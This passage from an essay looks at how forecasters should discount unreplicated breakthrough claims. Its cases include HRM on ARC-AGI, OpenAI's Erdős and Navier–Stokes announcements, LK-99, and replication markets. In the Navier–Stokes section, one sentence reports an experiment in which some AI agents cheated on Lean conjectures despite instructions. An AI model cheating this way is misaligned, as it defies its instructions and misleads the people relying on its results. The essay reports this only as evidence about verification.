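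ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, had the code and checked the claim itself. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, nine points below its score on the public set. With so few puzzles, luck alone typically moves a score by about five points, and nobody had matched the difficulty of the two sets. ARC Prize considered the drop on the high side of normal variation and called 32% impressive for such a small model. The model scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

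Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI laboratory Ndea, then led experiments that changed one component at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Comes within about 5 points, without tuning |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | Adds 13 points |
| Train with up to 8 rounds of revision instead of 1 | Doubles the score |
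| Train only on the puzzles in the evaluation set | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

The hierarchy contributed little. Even the five-point gap between HRM and the transformer may be partly due to HRM's greater compute. Most of the performance came from repeated revision during training, which the original paper hardly discussed, and from training on the example pairs of the test puzzles. This isn't cheating, because it never saw the test answers, but the model learns those particular puzzles and not a general skill. Each puzzle comes with an identifier, and the model can only handle identifiers from its training.

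Later work supports this account. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won ARC Prize's 2025 best paper award. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model's score drops to zero when the puzzle's identifier is blank. Almost 11 points of its accuracy came from a vote over 1,000 attempts. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) accepts that the hierarchy isn't the main cause, but reports that other changes raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

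Forecasters would have been wrong to dismiss HRM as a fluke or to expect brain-like hierarchies to spread through the field. ARC Prize could work this out because Sapient had released its code and a full run cost less than $150. Few outsiders could afford the same experiments on a frontier model.

### Ten problems that were not open

OpenAI's mistaken claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems also started from a real result. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, 2025).

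Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list on his website erdosproblems.com, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not personally know of a solution. Finding the papers that Bloom had missed was useful, but it is evidence about literature search, not about new mathematics.

One person who knew how the list was made found the mistake without needing to read a proof, and OpenAI could have asked him before posting.

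### The unit-distance disproof

Seven months later, OpenAI did ask outside mathematicians to check a proof before announcing the result. On 20 May 2026 it announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Bloom and eight others wrote a companion paper. Sellke, who had joined OpenAI by then, was one of the two people who asked the number theorist Daniel Litt to check the argument.

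The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. A finer grid gives more pairs per point. At a spacing of 1/5, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, four reached by moving straight along the grid and eight by moving 3/5 in one direction and 4/5 in the other. At a spacing of 1/65 it has 36, but a grid that fine needs 4,225 points for every unit square, so the number of neighbours grows much more slowly than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

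The model found arrangements in which the number of neighbours per point grows as a fixed power, n^δ, of the number of points n. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to a simple number system, the whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. The model replaced it with a sequence of richer number systems whose points form grids in higher and higher dimensions, then projected those grids onto the plane. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof with δ of about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, another of the nine, improved this to 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026). Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the result matters for what it disproves, since even with Sawin's exponent n^δ reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10^21 points.

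The outside mathematicians checked the proof's correctness thoroughly by rewriting it themselves, and Litt was quickly convinced. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. They also recognized similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. Nobody had applied those ideas to this problem before, so the result was new in a way that October's results were not.

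Bloom had put the problem on a "Top 10" list in April, partly to show that not all Erdős problems are easy. AI solved it about a month later, which he had not expected. His explanation of why people had missed the answer resembles the case of the overlooked classical algorithms. Most people had believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture, and few of those who doubted it also knew the relevant number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood, another co-author, thought the assembled experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

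### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI did not arrange for outside readers before announcing its largest claim. On 8 September 2026 it told reporters on a press call that an internal system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel and produced the claimed proof that such a breakdown is possible about 88 hours after the effort began.

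When OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof on a press call, it had not released anything that outsiders could check. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released proofs of related results with Lean files. The Next Web drew the contrast in its headline, *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. The article also cited a Google DeepMind experiment in which 14% of AI agents working on Lean conjectures cheated despite instructions not to. By the next day, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the paper and a Lean version were public. A forecaster who waited for the proof instead of updating on the press call would have been about a day late.

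The Lean kernel settles whether the proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches the prize problem. The official description offers four versions of the problem. OpenAI's system proved C and D, the two in which the flow breaks down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American concluded that "the Clay problem, as written, is solved", but added that many experts picture the problem without a force, and that nobody knows whether the method extends to that case. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

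OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says plainly that the result resolves the prize problem, and gives its own purpose as reporting on the progress of the company's models. OpenAI also said that it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web read this as a sign of doubt about whether the proof met the criteria, but that inference seems weak given OpenAI's account.

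Few organizations could repeat the run, which cost several million dollars by OpenAI's estimate and used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. This hardly matters for the mathematics, because anyone can run the Lean check. But confirming a claimed training speedup at full scale requires paying for the training again.

The Lean files also can't show how much of the discovery was the system's own. Both the OpenAI agents and the rival team relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI, an intellectual debt that Quanta describes as clear. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from what the pair typed into its products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release, but says it cannot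 rule out that anonymized usage data helped improve its models. The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters if the proof is used to measure what AI agents can do without a human lead to follow. Nobody outside the company can inspect the training data that would settle it.

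## How much to discount an unreplicated breakthrough

Forecasters often have to use a claim before outside researchers have checked it. The discount for this uncertainty depends on the probability that the claim will hold and on how much of the gain is likely to remain if it holds only partly. Both estimates should change as checks come in and as time passes without a refutation.

### Updating when nobody has refuted a claim

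Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose six months have passed and nobody has refuted the claim. Ignoring mistaken refutations, a true claim always lasts that long, so the numerator is 1. If 40% of false claims also last six months, the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.625, a probability of 0.625/1.625, or 38%.

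Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. If all the true claims and 40% of the false ones (32) are left after six months, then 20 of the remaining 52 claims, or 38%, are true. The 20% and 40% figures are illustrative.

If critics again refuted 60% of the remaining false claims over the next six months, the probability that a surviving claim is true would reach 61%. It will usually rise less, because critics tend to find the easy errors first, so the false claims that remain have errors that are harder to find.

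The value of silence also depends on the kind of failure. Proof errors in the record mostly came to light much sooner than rival algorithms appeared. Applying Laplace's (s + 1)/(n + 2) formula to the three errors and five rivals gives rough estimates of how many flawed claims are still standing after a given time. The last two columns show what happens to a forecaster who starts at 50%:

| Time without a refutation | Faulty proofs still standing | Beatable speedups still unbeaten | Probability that the proof is right | Probability that no rival will turn up |
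|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 40% | 86% | 71% | 54% |
| One year | 40% | 71% | 71% | 58% |
| Three years | 20% | 57% | 83% | 64% |

A month without reported problems is therefore good evidence that a proof is correct, but almost no evidence against the existence of a competing algorithm that would remove the speedup. The estimates come from very few cases and leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the true survival shares are probably higher and the probabilities in the last two columns are probably too high.

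The lack of a refutation also counts as evidence only if someone has tried to find a flaw. Suppose a capable critic would find the flaw in a false claim within six months 60% of the time, but there is only a 10% chance that one has tried. Then 94% of false claims survive those six months, and a forecaster who started at 20% should move only to 21%, compared with 38% if a critic had certainly tried. The claimed quantum speedup for the modulo 3 problem was in roughly this position. It stood for four years although a classical answer had been in print since 2007.

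An actual replication can move a forecast much further. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) calculates how one attempt should change belief in a published economics experiment that only just reached statistical significance. Before any replication, there is a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers this to 2%, and a failed one raises it only to 21%. Success therefore divides the odds of a near-zero effect by about nine, while failure multiplies them by only 1.4. Failure is weaker evidence because small experiments often miss real effects, so replications often fail whether or not the effect is real.

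How much a failed replication in AI tells us depends on how it was done. If an outsider retrains a model with a fraction of the original compute and sees no gain, that is weak evidence against the claim, because the experiment may be too small to show the gain. Getting a different result from the developer's own code is much stronger evidence, as happened when others tried Sakana's GPU kernels.

### Separate estimates for correct, unmatched and usable

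One probability that a breakthrough is "real" is hard to use, because a proof can be right and the algorithm useless. It is better to estimate whether the claim is correct, then whether it will stay unmatched if it is correct, then whether it is usable if it is both. The three numbers can then be multiplied. The table does this for three announcements, and all the percentages are illustrations:

| Announcement | Correct | Unmatched for five years, if correct | Usable, if both | All three |
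|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists post a preprint claiming an exponential quantum speedup, and nobody has checked the proof | 70% | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| A laboratory releases a faster classical algorithm, with a machine-checked proof that covers the running time | 98% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| A company says that a new method halves the compute needed for training, and releases no code | 80% | 45% | 70% | 25% |

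The record would support a higher chance that the preprint is correct, since 12 of the 14 exponential claims counted earlier were. But that list misses the errors that colleagues caught in private, and both of its failures were lattice algorithms with long, unfamiliar proofs. Of the nine correct claims whose advantage nobody has proved, six are still unmatched. The estimate that the preprint's advantage will last is slightly lower, at 60%, because some of those claims are new and have had little time to fail. Adding the three claims with a proved advantage makes nine that are correct and unmatched. None of these is indisputably usable, so Laplace's formula gives a 9% chance that the next one will be.

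The machine-checked algorithm has a 98% chance of passing the first test, and the other 2% allows for a formal statement that differs from the announced one. Formalizing the preprint's proof would raise its chance of passing that test from 70% to 98%, but its chance of passing all three tests would only rise from 4% to 6%.

The company's claim has the weakest evidence but the best chance of mattering in practice. The company measured its gain at a size people actually run, whereas a theorem about growth rates includes no measurement. The main risk is a badly tuned baseline, which is why the second number is low. Outsiders could quickly check the baseline if they had the code, so a forecaster can reasonably lower the estimate when a company could easily have released code and did not. The reduction should be small, because a company also has a commercial reason to keep a valuable method secret.

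### From probability to the size of the gain

Many claims shrink without disappearing. Suppose a company announces a tenfold efficiency gain, and a forecaster gives it a 30% chance of holding in full, a 40% chance of shrinking to twofold and a 30% chance of vanishing, which leaves a factor of 1. The ordinary average of the three outcomes is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1, or 4.1. For most forecasts the better summary is the logarithmic average,

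10^0.3 × 2^0.4 × 1^0.3 = 2.0 × 1.32 = 2.6.

Efficiency gains multiply one another. If a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, a speedup of a given size always saves the same amount of time, and that time is proportional to the logarithm of the speedup. Averaging the logarithms of speedups is therefore equivalent to averaging the time they save.

Showing this on a timeline requires a measure that combines better algorithms with more hardware. METR used "effective compute" in a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Effective compute is how many times an older model's computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute, on algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute.

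Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, 2.5-fold from hardware and spending and fourfold from algorithms, and a forecaster expects a milestone in 36 months. If an announced tenfold gain holds in full, the milestone comes 12 months sooner. If only a twofold gain holds, it comes 3.6 months sooner, because log 2 is 0.3 of log 10. With a 30% chance of the full gain, a 40% chance of a twofold gain, and a 30% chance of no gain, the expected saving is 0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 3.6, or about 5 months, equivalent to a 2.6-fold gain. Using the ordinary average gain of 4.1-fold would give more than 7 months.

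Even 5 months is usually too much, because the trend already includes breakthroughs. The fourfold yearly improvement in algorithms came from similar work, announced or not, and the forecaster has already assumed that more will follow. Only gains beyond the usual yearly total should move the date. If the year's other algorithmic gains, after similar discounts, multiply to twofold, the new one raises the total to 2 × 2.6, or about 5.3, against an expected 4. The excess is a factor of 1.3, worth about six weeks.

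| How the forecaster counts the announcement | Factor | Milestone expected in |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 36 months |
| Accepts the claim in full | 10 | 24 months |
| Discounts it | 2.6 | 31 months |
| Discounts it and counts only the excess over the trend | 1.3 | about 34½ months |

In this example, the 30% chance that the whole gain is real may matter more than the average. If it is real, the year's total would be 20-fold, five times the usual amount, and the milestone would be more than eight months closer. Someone preparing for an early arrival should plan for that outcome as well as for the six-week average.

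The 30/40/30 split is invented, but there is some evidence from social and behavioral science on how much claims shrink. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports on SCORE, a seven-year, US-funded project with 865 researchers. The team tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49%. The average effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, about 40% of its original size. The invented split keeps a similar share of the claimed gain, 42% on a logarithmic scale.

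Social science experiments are very different from training runs, so the match is reassuring but not strong evidence. One cause of the shrinkage does apply to both, though. Vu and Faridani point out that results just past a significance threshold tend to overstate the true effect because many of them got there partly by luck, which they call the winner's curse. A laboratory that tries 50 training tricks and announces the best one is selecting for luck in the same way.

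The gain from an exponential speedup depends on the problem size, so a forecaster has to choose a size before discounting the gain. On any 3-SAT formula small enough for a computer to store, OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search, so it gives no speedup even if the theorem is certain to be correct.

### Markets for replications

Researchers have tested, mostly in psychology and economics, how well people can estimate the probability that a published finding will replicate. Before a team repeats a set of published experiments, other academics trade contracts that pay one token if a given finding replicates and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.7 tokens implies a 70% chance of replication.

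*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. If a price above 0.5 counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, the markets were right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a survey of the same people. Traders were too optimistic, since the average price was 0.63 but only 49% of the findings replicated.

A forecaster can correct for this by dividing the market odds by about 1.7, since the market odds were 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7, and the actual odds were close to 1. This turns a price of 63% into 49% and a price of 80% into 70%. The correction is crude because it assumes the same bias at every price, but the bias was in the same direction in three of the four projects and negligible in the fourth, where 62% of findings replicated and the average price was 63%.

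Prediction-market traders may add little to what the original paper already contains. Vu and Faridani's model predicted replications with a smaller average squared error than the markets did, using only each finding's p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong as the reported one if there were no effect). The model gives a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 a one-in-four chance of replicating at the same sample size. The chance reaches 80% only for p-values below 0.00006.

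The closest evidence on unreviewed work supports the same conclusion. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* found that a starting price based on the p-value classified 76% of outcomes correctly, while the final price after trading classified 69% correctly. The sample is small and the error ranges overlap, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

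AI announcements rarely include a p-value, but a forecaster can instead check how far the reported gain exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. A five-point improvement on a test of 100 puzzles, where luck alone moves scores by about five points, is like a p-value near the threshold. Checking this margin first takes very little work and may provide most of the benefit of a prediction market.

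SCORE's human forecasters did about as well as those in the earlier projects. Two methods of collecting expert judgments were right 76% and 78% of the time, on a set that The New York Times (2026) puts at 132 replications. Three automated systems were unreliable, but they are a poor guide to current AI, since SCORE began in 2019 and forecasting programs have become much better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten AI forecasting programs came within 0.26 points per question of ten professional forecasters, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Nobody has shown that the same programs can predict replications, but if they can, every notable preprint could be given a probability of replicating on the day it appears.

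Such probabilities would also help decide what to check first. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* used market prices to choose which studies to repeat. Participants' average beliefs in a survey had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes of 26 replications (plausible range 0.11 to 0.69). Such beliefs can help rank claims, but they are far too imprecise to replace replication.

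### LK-99

In the summer of 2023, a much larger and less specialized crowd bet on a single claim. On 22 July, a start-up in Seoul reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Every known superconductor needs extreme cold or pressure, so the discovery would have transformed power transmission and magnets. The evidence included a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet and a sharp drop in electrical resistance at about 400 kelvin (127 °C).

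In late July, Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* described it as reassuring that two large markets, with more than 2,000 traders, agreed to within one percentage point. The same blog's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reports that prices on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi had risen quickly to the 40s and 50s, then fallen to between 5% and 10%. The peak on Manifold, which uses play money, later turned out to have been around 60%.

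Researchers checked the LK-99 claim quickly. University of Illinois (2023) quoted *Nature* on 23 August as saying that dozens of replication efforts had left many specialists confident that LK-99 was not a superconductor. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99 (2023)* traced the anomalies to copper sulfide, an impurity that goes through a phase transition. So some of the reported measurements were real, but superconductivity was the wrong explanation for them.

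Astral Codex Ten blamed the markets for following media excitement when good physicists were skeptical all along. On Manifold, people with strong forecasting records placed the largest bets against LK-99, while people without such records placed the largest bets in favor. Informed traders bet too little to hold the price down. The agreement between the two markets was no reassurance, because traders in both were reading the same social media posts.

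The traders' move from 20% to 60% multiplied the odds by six. By Bayes' rule, that is justified only if the new evidence was six times as likely for a real superconductor as for a mistake. Marcus Schwarting tried a more mechanical approach in a chapter of *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024). He used a language model to label 160 papers on LK-99, based on their abstracts, as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral. He started with a probability of 20% and used a formula to update it after each paper, giving more weight to journals with higher impact factors. The estimate never passed 30% and was below 1% by mid-September 2023.

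That result makes the method look better than it is, because Schwarting built it after the answer was known and chose the 20% starting probability to resemble the market's. The method also treats each paper as separate evidence, although many relied on the same samples or arguments. Still, the result shows that the published evidence never did much to justify a price near 60%.

Part of the confusion came from the questions' different criteria. The two big markets would pay out if any replication was positive, and with dozens of laboratories trying, the chance that at least one would report success by mistake was considerable. If each of 30 teams had a 2% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 45%. Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) covered only the first attempt, and its 417 forecasters settled on 10%. The stricter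 *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), also on Metaculus, ended at 0.1%.

Similar markets now exist for quantum computing. In mid-2026, Polymarket traders gave a 16% chance that a quantum computer would derive an existing Bitcoin address's private key by the end of 2027, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. Aaronson thought this was probably too optimistic about the hardware, though some specialists think it is possible within a few years. The finance researcher Richard Borghesi advises treating such prices as one signal among many, especially when traders lack specialist knowledge. His advice fits past results. Academics who traded on findings in their own fields were right about three-quarters of the time, while open markets on a viral claim peaked at four to six times the probability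 that Metaculus forecasters gave to a narrower question.

### Whether the quantum record applies to AI

AI forecasters could use the failure rates of quantum claims as a starting point for judging AI announcements. The incentives are similar, since companies in both fields raise money and recruit staff on the strength of their results and decide which results to announce. Both fields also produce weak comparisons, because the claimant knows the new method well and has little reason to spend months improving the old one. Google chose the simulation method behind its 10,000-year estimate in 2019, and the inventors of new optimizers chose the settings for the AdamW runs that they beat.

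But AI claims can be easier to verify. A growing share of AI results in mathematics comes with a computer-checked proof, and OpenAI produced and verified one for its Navier–Stokes result in 17 hours. No such proof exists for a claim that every classical computer would be too slow. AI laboratories also use their own training methods, so they find out within months if a method fails, because the next model is worse or more expensive. Claims about random quantum circuits don't get this test, because nobody depends on the circuits' output.

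The strongest evidence against heavy scepticism is the recent record of AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. It did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because of doubt that success on hard problems with known answers would carry over to new ones.

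Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks readers should have expected what leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months, or one to three times the promised wait.

Other forecasters were less far off. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress, had made for the end of 2025. They had answered a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter:

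| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
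| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Underestimation was not universal. People who followed the field closely were roughly right on most of the benchmarks, overestimated one, and were far off on money. The AI Digest's survey covers only one year, and its respondents chose to take part.

Todd's finding and the quantum record concern different kinds of claims. Todd scored forecasts of measured quantities, such as test results and revenue. None of those forecasts was about whether an announced method would survive a comparison with its best rival. In the quantum experiments, too, the measured fidelities held up, but the estimate of how long a classical computer would take did not.

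For AI, a forecaster should therefore mostly accept what a system is reported to have done and discount claims about how it compares with earlier work or simpler methods. GPT-5 did find proofs for ten Erdős problems, but the problems were not "previously unsolved". The Hierarchical Reasoning Model did score well for its size, but its hierarchy was not the reason. Sakana's kernels are an exception because the measurement itself was wrong, so the rule also needs a test that someone other than the system controls.

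Losing to a rival can also mean different things in the two fields. If a classical program catches up with a quantum computer, the quantum company loses its advantage, but more people can now do the computation, so someone forecasting when the task becomes feasible should count the rival as progress. An AI efficiency claim that fails against a well-tuned baseline is worse news, because the old method could do as well all along. The two cases call for opposite corrections to a timeline, although both count as failures at the unmatched level.

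### Doubting announcements while trusting the trend

A forecaster can doubt most individual breakthroughs and still expect rapid progress. Suppose ten papers a year each claim to double training efficiency, and each has a 20% chance of being right and is otherwise worthless. A sceptic who rejects all of them will be right 80% of the time. But on average two are real, and two doublings are a fourfold gain, which is the rate of algorithmic progress assumed above. The chance that none is real is 0.8^10, or 11%.

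This works because the errors partly cancel, which requires the claims to fail independently. If all ten papers used the same flawed benchmark, they could fail together, as the photon experiments did. The average would still be two doublings, but bad years would be much more common.

A trend in revenue or in independently measured test scores already excludes the announcements that came to nothing, so a forecaster who discounts both individual breakthroughs and this trend for hype counts the same failures twice. In early 2025, when it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, Todd made a related mistake by often forecasting a point halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. Progress stayed on the faster trend. A trend made of companies' own efficiency claims, however, still needs the discount.

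Trusting the trend also means not reacting to events it already predicted. If a forecaster gave an event a probability of q, observing it can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/q. Participants in a METR survey reasoned this way. METR asked superforecasters and AI forecasting specialists how likely a threefold acceleration of progress was before 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8%, rising to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Neither group thought that beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, because many already expected it by 2027. If the superforecasters had thought it 80% likely, seeing it happen could have raised their 8% to at most 10%. The survey had only 18 participants, so its numbers are suggestive at best.

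A claim that would break the trend needs far stronger evidence. AI Impacts' historical survey puts the chance of a jump worth more than a century of progress at about 0.1% per trend per year. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 90% requires a likelihood ratio of about 9,000. A press release cannot provide that, because companies also issue press releases about results that fail. A machine-checked proof can come close if its statement is short and specialists have read it. For Navier–Stokes, the proof was public about a day after the press call. If checking will take years, as with a search for a rival algorithm, the forecaster has to act on the discounted estimate until then.
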